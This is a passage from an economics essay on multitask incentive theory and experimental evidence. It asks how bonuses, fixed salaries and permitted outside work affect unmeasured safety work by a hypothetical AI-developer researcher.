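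The warning weakens if an employer can limit side work. If Ruth may work for the non-profit only on alternate Fridays, she averages about four hours a week there. In the example, four hours bring her $520 and cost her employer $400, so the role is worth allowing even under fixed pay. The same is true of any enforceable limit below 10 hours. But the limit doesn't cover her attention. Ruth may spend a Tuesday afternoon thinking about the non-profit's problem while she reads her employer's logs, which a timesheet would not show.

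A company deciding which outside roles to allow may count only its own benefits, as it may when it sets a bonus. It will then allow some roles where the lost safety work harms the public more than the role benefits the employee. Because it will also ignore what the public gains from the non-profit's tests, it may bar other roles that would do good.

### Career concerns

Even without bonuses, people have a reason to do inside work well, because others will judge their ability by the results and pay or hire them accordingly. Economists call this motive career concerns. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, trace the idea to Eugene Fama and Holmstrom. Fama argued in 1980 that career concerns could replace incentive contracts, but Holmstrom showed in 1982 that they do not produce the efficient amount of effort.

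Employers don't know how able Ruth is, so they judge her by her results, which reflect ability, effort and luck. She can seem more able by working harder. Employers expect this and allow for it, but she still has to keep it up, because if she worked less, they would take her weaker results as a sign of less ability. Her motive to work hard is strongest early in her career, when employers know least about her and she has the most years of pay ahead.

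*Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2004) uses career concerns to dispute the case for strict limits on outside work. If outsiders pay for a reputation that people build in their main job, permission to work outside makes that reputation more valuable, and people work harder in the main job to earn it. The journal version, *Job Design in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, 2012), applies the argument to American professors and to doctors who work in both public and private health care.

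Their model has two periods. In the first, Ruth works only for her employer and produces

y = e + η + ε

where e is her effort, η her ability and ε luck. Neither she nor anyone else knows η at the start. Everyone, including outside employers, sees y, but no court could verify it, so her contract can't depend on it. After seeing y, people revise their estimate of her ability. One more unit of effort raises that estimate by

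k = ση² / (ση² + σε²)

where ση² measures how much ability varies between people and σε² how much luck varies. If results are mostly luck, k is close to zero.

In the second period, Ruth's pay reflects the new estimate. If she has permission, she can split her effort between her employer and an outside role, and the pay from that role may rise with her perceived ability. Let γ be the extra outside pay for one more unit of perceived ability.

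The table shows a simple case in which ability and luck have equal variance, so k is one half. Ruth captures the whole value of a better reputation, and effort e reduces her payoff by ½e². In the second period she still gets a reward of one half per unit of inside effort, perhaps because of her later career. She earns ½√i from i units of outside effort, plus an amount that depends on her reputation.

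| Outside role | Inside effort, first period | Inside effort, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Allowed, γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Allowed, γ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Allowed, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

When outside pay doesn't depend on an employee's ability, letting her work outside only draws effort away from her main job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom said it would. The same happens if everyone already knows how able she is, because outsiders then learn nothing new from her results. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu state both cases as their Proposition 1. Otherwise, permission to work outside raises her effort on the main job in the first period and lowers it in the second, and the net effect depends on how much outsiders pay for reputation.

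For the gain in early effort to hold in general, Ruth must know in advance that she will have permission, and ability must raise outside pay. A further condition applies if able people also earn more for each extra hour outside, because they will then be more distracted once they have permission. What ability adds to outside pay before any outside effort must exceed

((1 − β)/κ) · viη

where viη is the amount that ability adds to the return on outside effort, κ is a lower bound on how fast that return falls as outside effort grows, and β is the reward for inside effort in the second period. With β equal to one the condition hardly matters. It is most demanding when β is zero, which is the position of someone on fixed pay with no further career to think of. So their argument doesn't remove the danger in combining fixed pay with outside work, although it does show that the danger is smaller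 for people with a reputation still to make.

An employer can also wait and permit outside work only for those who did well in the first period. Under the same conditions this is the best policy, because able people gain most from outside work and the prospect of permission is another reason to work hard early on. But if managers at an AI developer permitted outside roles for the safety researchers who had finished the most test suites, permission would act as a bonus for suites, and Ruth would have a reason to neglect her search even though her salary was fixed.

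### Keeping able people, and what permission costs later

Allowing outside work can also affect who stays. Suppose that one more unit of perceived ability raises Ruth's value to her employer by 1, her best offer elsewhere by 1.2, and the combined value of her job and an outside role by 1.5. She will stay if her employer allows outside work. If it doesn't, she will quit if she does well enough in the first period, and the employer will be left with the people who did less well.

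Casas-Arce and Hejeebu give the example of the BBC, which banned its reporters from writing newspaper columns after the Hutton inquiry into the death of the British weapons expert David Kelly. Several well-known journalists then announced that they would leave. A few departures after a public row are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that a ban will do the most harm among people with valuable reputations.

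Allowing outside work probably helps retention less at AI developers than in the model, because staff with large amounts of unvested equity already have a strong reason to stay. Permission to teach or advise could matter more at the UK AI Security Institute or METR, which can't offer shares.

Casas-Arce and Hejeebu acknowledge two drawbacks. Inside effort falls once outside work begins, as the second column of figures above shows. The other drawback arises when outside work also reveals ability, because employers then have two sources of evidence about Ruth and give less weight to her inside results. Suppose that each period's result is as informative about her ability as everything employers knew before she started. Without an outside role, one more unit of inside effort in the second period would raise their estimate of her ability by a third of a unit. If her outside work is equally informative,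 the same effort raises it by only a quarter of a unit. The reputational reward for inside work therefore falls by 25%, even if she has plenty of time for both jobs.

The simple rule also may not hold in long employment relationships. Olsen and Torsvik (2000), in *Discretion and Incentives in Organizations*, study an employer who learns about the job or the worker over several periods. A good result can lead the employer to demand more next time for the same pay, so the worker holds back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. When measurement gets worse and the employer cuts the bonus, this reason to hold back may shrink too. Total incentives can then rise, and the employer can allow more outside work instead of less. Meyer, Olsen and Torsvik (1995), in *Limited Intertemporal Commitment and Job Design*, had already found that the usual advice to give each task to one person and group tasks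 by how easy they are to measure can fail when employers can't commit to pay far in advance.

The ratchet effect could well apply to Ruth's benchmark, where a quick quarter might lead to a higher target for the next one. It applies much less to her search, which leaves no result to base a target on. Olsen and Torsvik's reversal is therefore a weak reason to relax the limits on people whose work is mostly unmeasured.

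### Published research and confidential checking

Casas-Arce and Hejeebu assume that outsiders see the same results as the employer. That assumption doesn't hold for much of Ruth's work. The non-profit can read her papers and try out her benchmark, but it can't see the logs she read or the colleague's evaluation that she corrected before launch, so that work doesn't improve her reputation with outsiders.

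In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, a doctor can treat more patients or spend more time on each. The hospital pays for the number of patients but can't pay for quality, because nobody could define quality well enough in a contract. Other hospitals hear about quality through professional networks, however, so it has a career reward. The two tasks compete for the doctor's effort, so a stronger reward for one reduces effort on the other. If the career reward for quality grows, the hospital may have to raise its payment for quantity to keep the two in balance.

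Published research, like the doctor's quality of care, may bring no bonus, but outsiders notice it. Confidential checking brings neither a bonus nor outside recognition. Suppose Ruth has the same cost function as in the earlier example, but her two tasks are now published research and confidential checking. If reputation is worth 0.25 to her for each unit of published work, she puts 1 unit of effort into research and 0.5 into checking. If permission to advise doubles the value of her reputation, research rises to 1.33 and checking falls to 0.33. Her employer, who pays her a fixed salary, would see more papers and might correctly conclude that the outside role had made her work harder, even though she was doing a third less checking.

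This is an inference from the two models, and no known study has tested it on safety staff. It also assumes that publishing and checking compete for a researcher's time. They may instead help each other, since a researcher who checks other people's evaluations for flaws should write better ones herself.

Even if outsiders could see every result of Ruth's search, that might not help the search much. Suppose luck varied nine times as much as ability, which is plausible when most weeks turn up nothing. Then k is 0.1. With γ at 0.5, permission would raise her first-period effort from 0.10 to 0.15, but the loss in the second period would still be 0.25. Her employer can't pay her for the search because its results are so noisy, and other employers can't judge her by it for the same reason. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu's argument is therefore weakest for hard-to-measure work, which was what most worried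 Holmstrom and Milgrom.

The field is small enough that safety researchers often know one another, so a former colleague can tell the non-profit that Ruth is a careful reviewer without revealing what she reviewed. Such recommendations would give confidential work some career reward. An employer could increase that reward by letting staff name the reviewers of a published evaluation, even where the reviews themselves stay secret.

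### Dedicated staff and moonlighters

The models so far have one type of worker, while Biglaiser and Ma's *Moonlighting* (2006) models a public health service with two types of doctor. Dedicated doctors treat public patients well because they care about them. The others care mainly about income and, if the rules allow it, refer some public patients to their own private practices, which Biglaiser and Ma call moonlighting.

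As long as dedicated doctors behave as before, allowing moonlighting always raises the total welfare of patients, since those who accept a referral expect to be better off. The quality of public care may go up or down. Patients can end up worse off if moonlighters do even less in the public clinic to save their energy for private patients, or if dedicated doctors give up their higher standards. Limits on private prices can then help by reducing the profit that draws doctors away, though they also reduce some of the benefits of private treatment.

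If the same applies to AI developers, the effect of an outside role depends on who takes it. A researcher who does only the checking her manager insists on has little unrewarded effort to withdraw, while someone like Ruth, who does much more than anyone could demand, has a lot. Colleagues' reactions may also matter, because those who do the tedious checks may start to feel foolish if those who skip them spend their Fridays advising start-ups for good pay. Biglaiser and Ma allow for dedicated doctors to change in this way, but we can't learn from their model how common this is.

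Motivation may also limit the harm. In *Dedicated Doctors* (Delfgaauw, 2007), altruistic doctors choose to work in the public service because they know that patients there would get worse treatment without them. A researcher who thinks this way, and believes nobody else at her company would run the search, will protect it even if she is allowed to work elsewhere. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) similarly concludes that employers have less reason to narrow the range of tasks in a job when moral standards motivate their workers. But an employer usually has to write one policy for everyone, and it can't easily tell the dedicated staff from the rest.

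### Time, reputation, learning and loyalty

An outside role can affect Ruth's inside work through time, reputation, learning and loyalty, and a rule that deals with one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, a limit on hours protects her time but doesn't change which of her work outsiders can see, so she is still drawn towards published research.

The most common argument for outside work is that people learn from it. An American librarians' association, which Casas-Arce and Hejeebu quote, encourages special collections staff to teach, lecture, write and consult because this helps their professional development. The non-profit tests models from several companies, so Ruth may see failures that her employer's models have not yet shown, and pick up methods that her own team doesn't use. In the earlier model, this would raise p, the value of her inside hours. Suppose she works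 40 hours a week and spends 15 of them outside, as in the fixed-pay example. The role then costs $375 more than it brings in, so she must learn enough to make each of her remaining 25 inside hours worth $15 more. If she spends only four hours a week outside, the role is worth allowing even if she learns nothing.

Learning can also draw Ruth's effort away from her main job. In a model by Michael Gibbs, an economist at the University of Chicago, learning is itself a source of motivation, and people drift towards the tasks that teach them most. Ruth may learn more from a new non-profit's unfamiliar problems than from a fifth year of the same logs. Confidentiality further limits the benefit to her employer. She can bring back a better way to search, but often not the particular failures she found, because they belong to another company.

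Loyalty to the outside body can alter her judgement as well as her effort. If she advises and holds shares in a start-up that sells testing tools, she may overrate them when her employer considers buying them. If she advises a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules, she may avoid criticising its methods, or her managers may discount her warnings. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu report that critics of company money in universities fear a similar loss of objectivity in research. Limiting her outside hours does little to prevent this, since an hour a month can create the conflict.

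The rules for American civil servants suggest that lawmakers worry more about loyalty than about time. *Outside Employment, "Moonlighting," by Federal Executive Branch Employees* (Maskell, 2012) explains that rank-and-file federal employees may generally take a second paid job as long as it doesn't create certain conflicts of interest, while some senior officials may not take any paid outside job. The theory would predict strict limits for the rank and file too, because they are on fixed salaries, much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's bureaucrat. The rules only partly contradict the theory, because it mainly concerns side work in office hours and most second jobs take place in the evening. But they do show that an employer can have a good reason to limit outside work that is unrelated to the time it takes.

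Outside ties also affect whether Ruth is willing to raise doubts at work. If the non-profit would hire her full-time, she risks less by telling a senior manager that a launch should wait. If it values her mainly because she works at a leading developer, she would lose both positions if she were dismissed, so the outside role would make her more cautious. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu describe the second situation at the English East India Company, whose staff in India traded privately and lost most of that income if the company dismissed them. This suited the company because it wanted obedience. An AI developer that wants honest objections should prefer outside roles that its staff could keep after leaving.

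### Roles that pay a dollar

An advisory role that pays almost nothing, like Dan Hendrycks's at xAI with its $1 salary, can still compete with the main job for a person's effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, v(t) stands for every personal benefit of the side activity, not just money. Interest, influence and the wish to prevent harm can all keep a person doing the work.

Suppose Ruth receives no fee and the benefit of 150t − 5t² in the earlier example comes entirely from satisfaction. Under fixed pay, she still spends 15 hours a week on the role. If the non-profit adds a fee of $50 an hour, she spends 20 hours and her total benefit rises to $2,000, which equals the value of the work her employer loses. The unpaid role therefore takes fewer hours but is harder to justify by the model's test, because it leaves Ruth and her employer with less to share. An employer that cares above all about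 the search should look at the hours the role takes, which the fee doesn't reliably indicate.

Token pay without shares removes the financial conflict of interest, but other loyalties remain, including friendship, belief in the organisation's purpose and the wish to keep a say in its decisions. A cap on fees, like Biglaiser and Ma's limits on private prices, wouldn't affect someone who didn't take the work for money.

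The models leave out a further difficulty with unpaid safety work. Much of Ruth's baseline effort may come from wanting to make AI safer, and advising the non-profit satisfies the same wish. After a productive Friday there, she may feel less need to spend Monday on the logs than she would after a day of paid work on something unrelated. But contact with people who share her concerns could also renew her commitment and increase her effort. Theory alone can't establish which effect is more common.

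In the model, Hendrycks would give an AI developer as much advice for a dollar as for $100,000, because a fixed fee, like Ruth's salary, affects only who accepts the role. A fee of a dollar will attract only people who want the role for other reasons, and they may be the people who would take it seriously. But outsiders can see an adviser's title and usually can't see the advice, so an adviser who rarely reads the company's documents can gain almost as much reputation from the role as one who studies them closely.

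## Experiments: what happens to unrewarded tasks when others are rewarded

We can't work out from theory alone whether a bonus for test suites would cut Ruth's search by a tenth or by half. Economists have measured such effects in other jobs by assigning pay schemes at random, so they can attribute any change in the unrewarded work to the pay and not to the sort of people who chose it. Their participants were mostly students, factory workers and teachers.

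### Rewarding one of two tasks

Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, divided students in Munich into 33 employers and 33 employees, who met a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. The employee chose an effort level from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks. Each unit of effort cost the employee 5 tokens, or 10 once total effort passed 10. The employer earned ten times the product of the two effort levels, so neglecting either task reduced the employer's earnings. Twelve units of effort earned 360 tokens if split 6 and 6, but 270 if split 9 and 3. Both players could see both effort levels, but a contract could reward only effort on the first task.

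When employers offered a wage plus a rate for each unit of the first task, employees put an average of 8.95 units into that task and 2.75 into the second, unpaid task. In 26 of 56 such contracts, they did the minimum on the unpaid task, as a purely selfish person would. Some employees gave it 3 to 5 units in the early rounds, but in the last two rounds the average was close to 1. A generous fixed wage increased effort on the unpaid task only a little, because many employees still did the minimum.

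Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied people at their usual jobs instead of students trading tokens for two hours. The 126 workers, at five electronics and clock factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, didn't know that an experiment was going on. They did simple jobs such as packing alarms and finishing clocks. Their managers were in a similar position to Ruth's manager. They counted each person's output but checked at most 5% of it for quality, and they couldn't trace a faulty piece to the person who made it.

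After a first round on normal pay, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round, usually a day later, the groups swapped. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every piece.

The bonus was roughly 40% of normal pay. Compared with the encouraging letter, it raised hourly output by 16.2% and, on the main estimate, raised the defect rate by 72.4%. In the raw averages, defects rose less, from 1.2% of all possible errors to 1.6%, an increase of a third that was only borderline significant (p = 0.06). The 72.4% figure comes from a regression that compares each worker with herself, which is a fairer comparison, but the regression uses logarithms and so needs an adjustment for the quarter of working hours that had no defects. Hong and colleagues report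 that the size of this adjustment doesn't affect their results, but the direction of the effect on defects still seems more certain than its size.

Even with the extra defects, the factories produced more good pieces per hour, so the bonus may have been worth paying. But a missed failure in an AI system could do far more harm than a badly packed alarm.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7% and defects didn't change significantly. The version Hong and colleagues published in 2018 reaches the same conclusion. They suspect that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit, and the theory suggests that these workers may also have given up some quality for speed long before the experiment began.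 The factories had chosen their own pay systems, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one. Still, it suggests that the risk to unmeasured work is greatest when an employer introduces a bonus for people who have been on fixed pay, as Ruth has.

The encouraging letter raised output about 9% above the normal level, and defects did not rise once the regression allowed for differences between workers. This gain, too, came from people on flat wages. An employer may therefore be able to raise the measured output of salaried staff somewhat by giving it attention, without the loss of quality that came with the bonus.

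### Unrewarded work that held up

Other experiments have found no loss of quality, including an earlier one by Tanjim Hossain and John List at one of the same Fujian factories. They offered a quantity bonus for tasks whose quality the managers could see.

Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor with academic referees, who resemble safety staff more than factory workers do because they are experts checking other people's work. The *Journal of Public Economics* paid some of its referees to submit their reports before a deadline. Those referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. But their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that people put in less effort where nobody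 can hold them responsible.

In laboratory and field experiments, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (*Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, 2012) found that workers on piece rates could produce more and better work than workers on fixed wages. They attribute this to workers' uncertainty about how well the employer can monitor them. An employer that offers a piece rate seems confident that it will notice careless work, so workers take more care. This probably wouldn't protect Ruth's search, because she knows that her manager can't tell a thorough search from a careless one, and a bonus for suites wouldn't persuade her otherwise.

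Experiments with teachers bear on Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example. A programme in Kenya rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' exam scores and penalised them for pupils who missed the exams. The experiment covered 100 rural schools, half of them controls (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, 2012). The programme ran for two years from 1998, and 24 of the 50 participating schools won prizes (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*). Pupils' scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams (Glewwe and colleagues, *Teacher Incentives*, 2010). Teachers attended no more often and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the test.

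A larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a different result. It covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Teachers received bonuses based on their pupils' average improvement in maths and language, and the average bonus was only 3% of annual pay. An early paper on the experiment, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries: Experimental Evidence from India*, reported gains of 0.19 standard deviations in maths and 0.12 in language. The maths gain would move a pupil ranked in the middle of a group of 100 up seven or eight places.

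*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) reports that pupils improved on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones. After two years they also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus, according to a summary by the Policy Design and Evaluation Lab at the University of California, San Diego. Schools with group bonuses did as well as schools with individual bonuses in the first year, but worse in the second. The second-year result is discouraging for a safety team that hopes to solve the problem of divided credit with group bonuses.

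Neither the Kenyan nor the Indian experiment found that unrewarded learning got worse, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Kenyan teachers didn't neglect their ordinary work after the prizes were introduced, since attendance and homework didn't change. Their extra effort was narrow and helped with one set of exams, while the Indian teachers' extra effort also helped pupils in other subjects.

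### What people do on fixed pay alone

An experiment can show that a bonus does harm compared with a fixed wage, but people may still work poorly for the fixed wage. The employers in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment could have offered a plain fixed wage by setting the rate for the first task to zero, but none did. In a related experiment with a single task, Fehr, Schmidt and Alexander Klein found that offering a generous fixed wage with a request for high effort worked very badly.

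These results are weak evidence against fixed pay at AI developers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed pay assumes that people do some of the work willingly, but every unit of effort cost the students tokens, and none of them had any interest in the task. The experiment was designed so that their baseline effort would be the minimum unless they cared about fairness.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, gave participants at a Harvard laboratory a task with more room for curiosity, which was to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that had worked well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The best strategy was to move to the school and sell a sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. Finding it meant changing several things at once, usually at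 a loss at first.

One group received a fixed wage, and another received half of the profits from all 20 periods. A third group received half of the profits from only the last ten periods, so early failures did not reduce their pay. Ederer and Manso call this third scheme the exploration contract.

| | Fixed wage | Share of all profits | Exploration contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 46 | 47 |
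| Choices away from the business district, first ten periods | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| At the school in the final period | 60% | 40% | Over 80% |
| Average time per decision | 24 seconds | 30 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average profit per period, in francs | 102 | 96 | 111 |

Fixed pay seems to have left people freer to explore than profit sharing did, although the difference in how many reached the school is only suggestive (p = 0.09). The evidence for a gap between fixed pay and the exploration contract is much stronger. People on the fixed wage spent less time on each decision, and only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the exploration contract. If Ruth resembles them, a fixed salary will leave her willing to try odd combinations of tools but may not make her write down which ones she has tried.

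Most people on the fixed wage recorded either everything or nothing. Baseline effort in a real team might split the same way, with some researchers searching thoroughly for no reward and others hardly searching at all, so that the average describes neither group. Among people on the fixed wage, 65% of those who kept good records reached the school, compared with 47% of the rest, but the groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

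Two more groups had the exploration contract, but were dismissed early if they earned less than 800 francs in the first ten periods. In the first group, 45% of those still playing at the end had found the school. The second group would receive 250 francs if dismissed, and 65% of them found it. The threat discouraged exploration because people could avoid dismissal by sticking to the old recipe. Ruth is in a similar position if she can pass every performance review by delivering suites. Her pay may be fixed for the year, but she could still lose her job after a long search that finds nothing.

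Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a replication of this experiment, with at least 379 participants in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed the replication as under way in March 2026.

The size of a fixed wage may also matter, although it has no effect on effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Slonim in which people who received a high flat wage for entering data did better work in return, but not more of it. This is encouraging for unmeasured work, but Hong and colleagues also cite research by Uri Gneezy and List in which the effect of an unconditional payment soon wore off. Someone who has earned $350,000 for several years may no longer think of her salary as a gift to repay.

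Fixed pay can also lower measured performance, even in work that takes thought. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* reports field experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which bonuses improved teams' performance even when the teams were already strongly motivated. So a developer that pays no benchmark bonuses in order to protect the search should expect some loss of benchmark performance.

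### Bonuses based on a manager's judgement

The employers in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment could also offer a fixed wage and say they might add a bonus afterwards if they were satisfied. Nobody could make them pay it, and they would never meet the same employee again. A selfish employer would keep the money, and a selfish employee who expected this would do the minimum.

Yet 267 of the 330 offers (81%) were of this kind. Employees then divided their effort almost equally between the two tasks. Their total effort was about the same as under the piece rate (12.05 units compared with 11.70), but the even division made it far more valuable. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens, compared with 67 under the piece rate, and employees earned more too. Employers paid more for greater effort, and about 25 tokens less for each unit of difference between the two tasks.

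The arrangement was fragile, though. Employees did the minimum on both tasks in a quarter of the accepted contracts, and employers paid nothing in 45 of the 175 cases where total effort was 10 or more. In the experiment, the employer could also always see both efforts. Ruth's manager can read her review of a colleague's evaluation and recognise that it is good, even if he could never prove it to a court, so a bonus of this kind might well reward her for it. But he can't see most of what she does when she searches.

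Managers may also overlook work they could have seen. In *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Manthei and Sliwka (2018) studied a bank where managers set bonuses by their own judgement. They found that effort and profits increased when managers in some branches gained access to figures on each employee's results. According to Sliwka's seminar summary, the improvement came from larger branches and from sales of products outside the bank's core business.

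Their explanation is that a manager with many employees can't follow everything they do and concentrates on the most profitable tasks, so employees do the same. Better figures helped the neglected products because their sales could be counted. The same reform might do less for Ruth's search, or even harm it. If her manager received a detailed record of every suite and nothing about the search, he might rely even more on the suites to judge her work.

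### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares four experiments that rewarded one kind of work and also measured another.

| Experiment | Reward | Duration | Unrewarded work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | A rate for each unit of one task | Ten separate rounds | A second task | Close to the minimum by the end |
| Hong and colleagues | A bonus for output, about 40% of normal pay | About a day | Avoiding defects | Worse among workers on flat wages |
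| Glewwe and colleagues | Prizes for exam scores | Two years | Learning measured by other exams | No gain |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | A bonus for pupils' progress, about 3% of annual pay | Two years | Science and social studies | Better |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because some tasks compete for time more than others. A factory worker who spends ten more seconds on one alarm has ten fewer for the next. In the classroom, a child who reads better can learn more from a science lesson, so language teaching helps science even if the teacher does nothing else. In the earlier model, C12 may be positive in the factory and closer to zero or negative in the classroom, though the teachers' results could also reflect benefits to pupils that have nothing to do with the teachers' own effort.

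What is measured may matter too. Indian pupils improved on conceptual questions, while Kenyan teachers responded with extra test preparation. The tests may not explain the difference, since the two programmes differed in many other ways. But a benchmark should help Ruth's search more if she can improve it only by understanding why models deceive their users than if she can extend it by copying old test cases.

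Whether people think they are being watched explains the contrast between the two Fujian experiments and fits the referees' behaviour. But observation alone is not enough to stop people neglecting unrewarded work. In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, employers could see the unrewarded task, but employees on piece rates still neglected it because the employer had no way to respond and would never deal with them again. In a factory, a manager who notices poor quality can reprimand someone the next day. Ruth's manager will work with her for years, so he has many ways to respond to careless work if he learns of it.

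A short experiment can overstate or understate how much people neglect unrewarded tasks. Workers in Fujian probably saw the bonus as a one-off chance, which gave them a reason to rush. If the factories had kept the bonus for a year, customers might have complained and managers might have tightened their checks. The Munich students, however, neglected the unpaid task more as they gained experience, which suggests that a short trial can miss some of the harm.

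A temporary reward can also change what people like doing. Grabe, Opitz and Sliwka (2025), in *Shaping Habits in Organizations*, randomly chose half of 829 service technicians in 15 companies to receive bonuses for regular sales activity over 12 weeks. Those technicians did more of it both during the 12 weeks and afterwards, and a survey suggested that they had come to like selling more. In Ruth's case, a few months of bonuses for suites might leave her preferring suites even after she returned to a fixed salary. Her baseline effort would then depend partly on how her employer had paid her before.

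The rewards also differ in size. A bonus worth 40% of a day's pay is a much stronger reason to cut corners than one worth 3% of a year's pay. No experiment here varied only the size of the reward, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between Fujian and Andhra Pradesh reward size explains.

In the last weeks before a launch, Ruth's search seems more likely to suffer, as quality did in the Fujian factories, than to hold up, as science lessons did in India. Her reviews of colleagues' work will probably suffer less, because those colleagues know who wrote them and will notice if she becomes careless.

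### From factories and classrooms to safety teams

Few experiments have tested these effects on people who do work like Ruth's. Bershadskyy and colleagues (2022) found that even experiments on software engineering rarely pay participants according to performance, although they often recruit professional developers. The referees are the closest group to safety researchers, but reviewing for a journal is a small part of a professor's job.

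*A Field Experiment on Uniform Incentives and Reward Attainability in Multitasking Service* (2026) suggests a problem with paying for the search itself. It describes a six-week trial of a bonus for resolving difficult cases in a very large company's live-chat service. The worry behind the trial is that when one bonus covers a broad category of work, staff may favour the cases that seem most likely to earn it. If Ruth earned a bonus for each new failure, she might look for the kinds of failure she already knew how to find.

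Rare disasters are almost impossible to study with experiments. An experimenter would need about 2,300 launches under each kind of pay to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% risk of failure per launch from a 1% risk, as in the earlier illustration, at the usual level of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues could detect a change in quality because factory workers often make small mistakes. An AI developer could use a similar method by planting known faults in a model and counting how many its researchers found, but this would only test for kinds of failure that someone had already thought of.

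Fehr and Schmidt kept every result confidential so that nobody could build a reputation, and the Fujian workers had little reason to think that one day's bonus would affect their future. Career concerns, which may draw safety researchers towards work that outsiders can see, therefore had little part in either result. None of these experiments offered participants outside work, so they provide no direct evidence about Ruth's Fridays at the non-profit.

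Most of the experiments compare a bonus with fixed pay, and none compares fixed pay with equity. The exploration contract is the most similar to equity, because it ignores early results and rewards later ones. Ederer and Manso suggest that a company could achieve a similar effect with shares that accumulate over an employee's tenure, or with stock options that vest slowly. Staff at AI developers often hold equity of this sort. But the lemonade sellers kept half of any extra profit in the later periods, whereas Ruth's shares would give her almost none of any value she added to the company. The sellers also learned after every period how well their latest idea had worked, while Ruth may never learn how well hers did.

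## Observed organisations: what changed when measurement or pay changed

Most experiments on pay end before people have settled into the new scheme. Universities, hospitals and companies sometimes change what they measure or pay for and keep the change for years, which lets researchers compare the work before and after. The people studied are doing their real jobs, and some have as much training and freedom as Ruth. But nobody assigned these changes at random, so other events in the same years may explain part of the difference.

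### Universities that changed what they rewarded

A professor usually earns a salary that doesn't depend on how this year's lectures or papers turn out. Her university can still use raises and promotions to steer her towards either teaching or research.

In *Changing Incentives in a Multitask Environment* (2001), James Brickley and Jerold Zimmerman studied such a change at the University of Rochester's business school, where both taught. The school had rewarded research above all, but in the early 1990s it began to give teaching more weight. Students' ratings of their teachers rose substantially and almost immediately. People rarely become much better teachers within a term or two, so the early rise probably came from extra effort, although learning and staff turnover contributed later. Research output appears to have fallen. One school's history can't rule out other causes, and ratings can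 rise because teachers mark more generously.

Bocconi University in Milan made the opposite change in 2005, when it strengthened the rewards for research. *Multitask agents and incentives* (De Philippis, 2015) found that professors then did more research and taught less well. According to the paper, career concerns explain this better than the money does. If that is right, Ruth's fixed salary will do little to protect her search as long as promotions go to whoever finishes the most test suites.

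The weaker researchers at Bocconi reacted most strongly and were also more likely to leave. Because good researchers tended to be good teachers too, these departures removed some of the worse teachers, which should have made up for part of the lost effort. The same could happen at an AI developer only if people who build benchmarks well also search well, and nobody seems to have measured this.

### Quebec's specialists and a partly fixed wage

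The closest evidence on fixed pay comes from hospital specialists in Quebec. Until 1999 most of them earned a fee for each service to a patient and nothing for teaching or administration. The government then offered them a mixed scheme. Those who joined received 300 Canadian dollars for each half-day in hospital and, on average, 41% of the old fee for each service. The half-day payment covered teaching, administration and time with patients, but not research, which hospitals and government grants typically paid for.

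*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) compared 423 specialists who switched from fees with 1,697 who stayed on them. The data covered the same people from 1996 to 2000, so the comparison could allow for lasting differences between the two groups.

| Among those who switched | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Volume of billed services | −6.15% |
| Hours a week with patients | −1.14 (−2.6%) |
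| Hours a week on teaching and administration | +0.53 (+7.9%) |
| Hours a week on research | −0.77 (−14.7%) |
| Annual income, in Canadian dollars | +17,290 (+8.1%) |

Billed services fell by more than hours with patients, so each service took longer. The manuscript gives the increase as 3.58%, the difference between the two percentage falls, while Dumont and colleagues' published abstract gives 3.81%, which comes from dividing hours by services. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, a weaker reward for the measured task led to less of it and left more time for other work.

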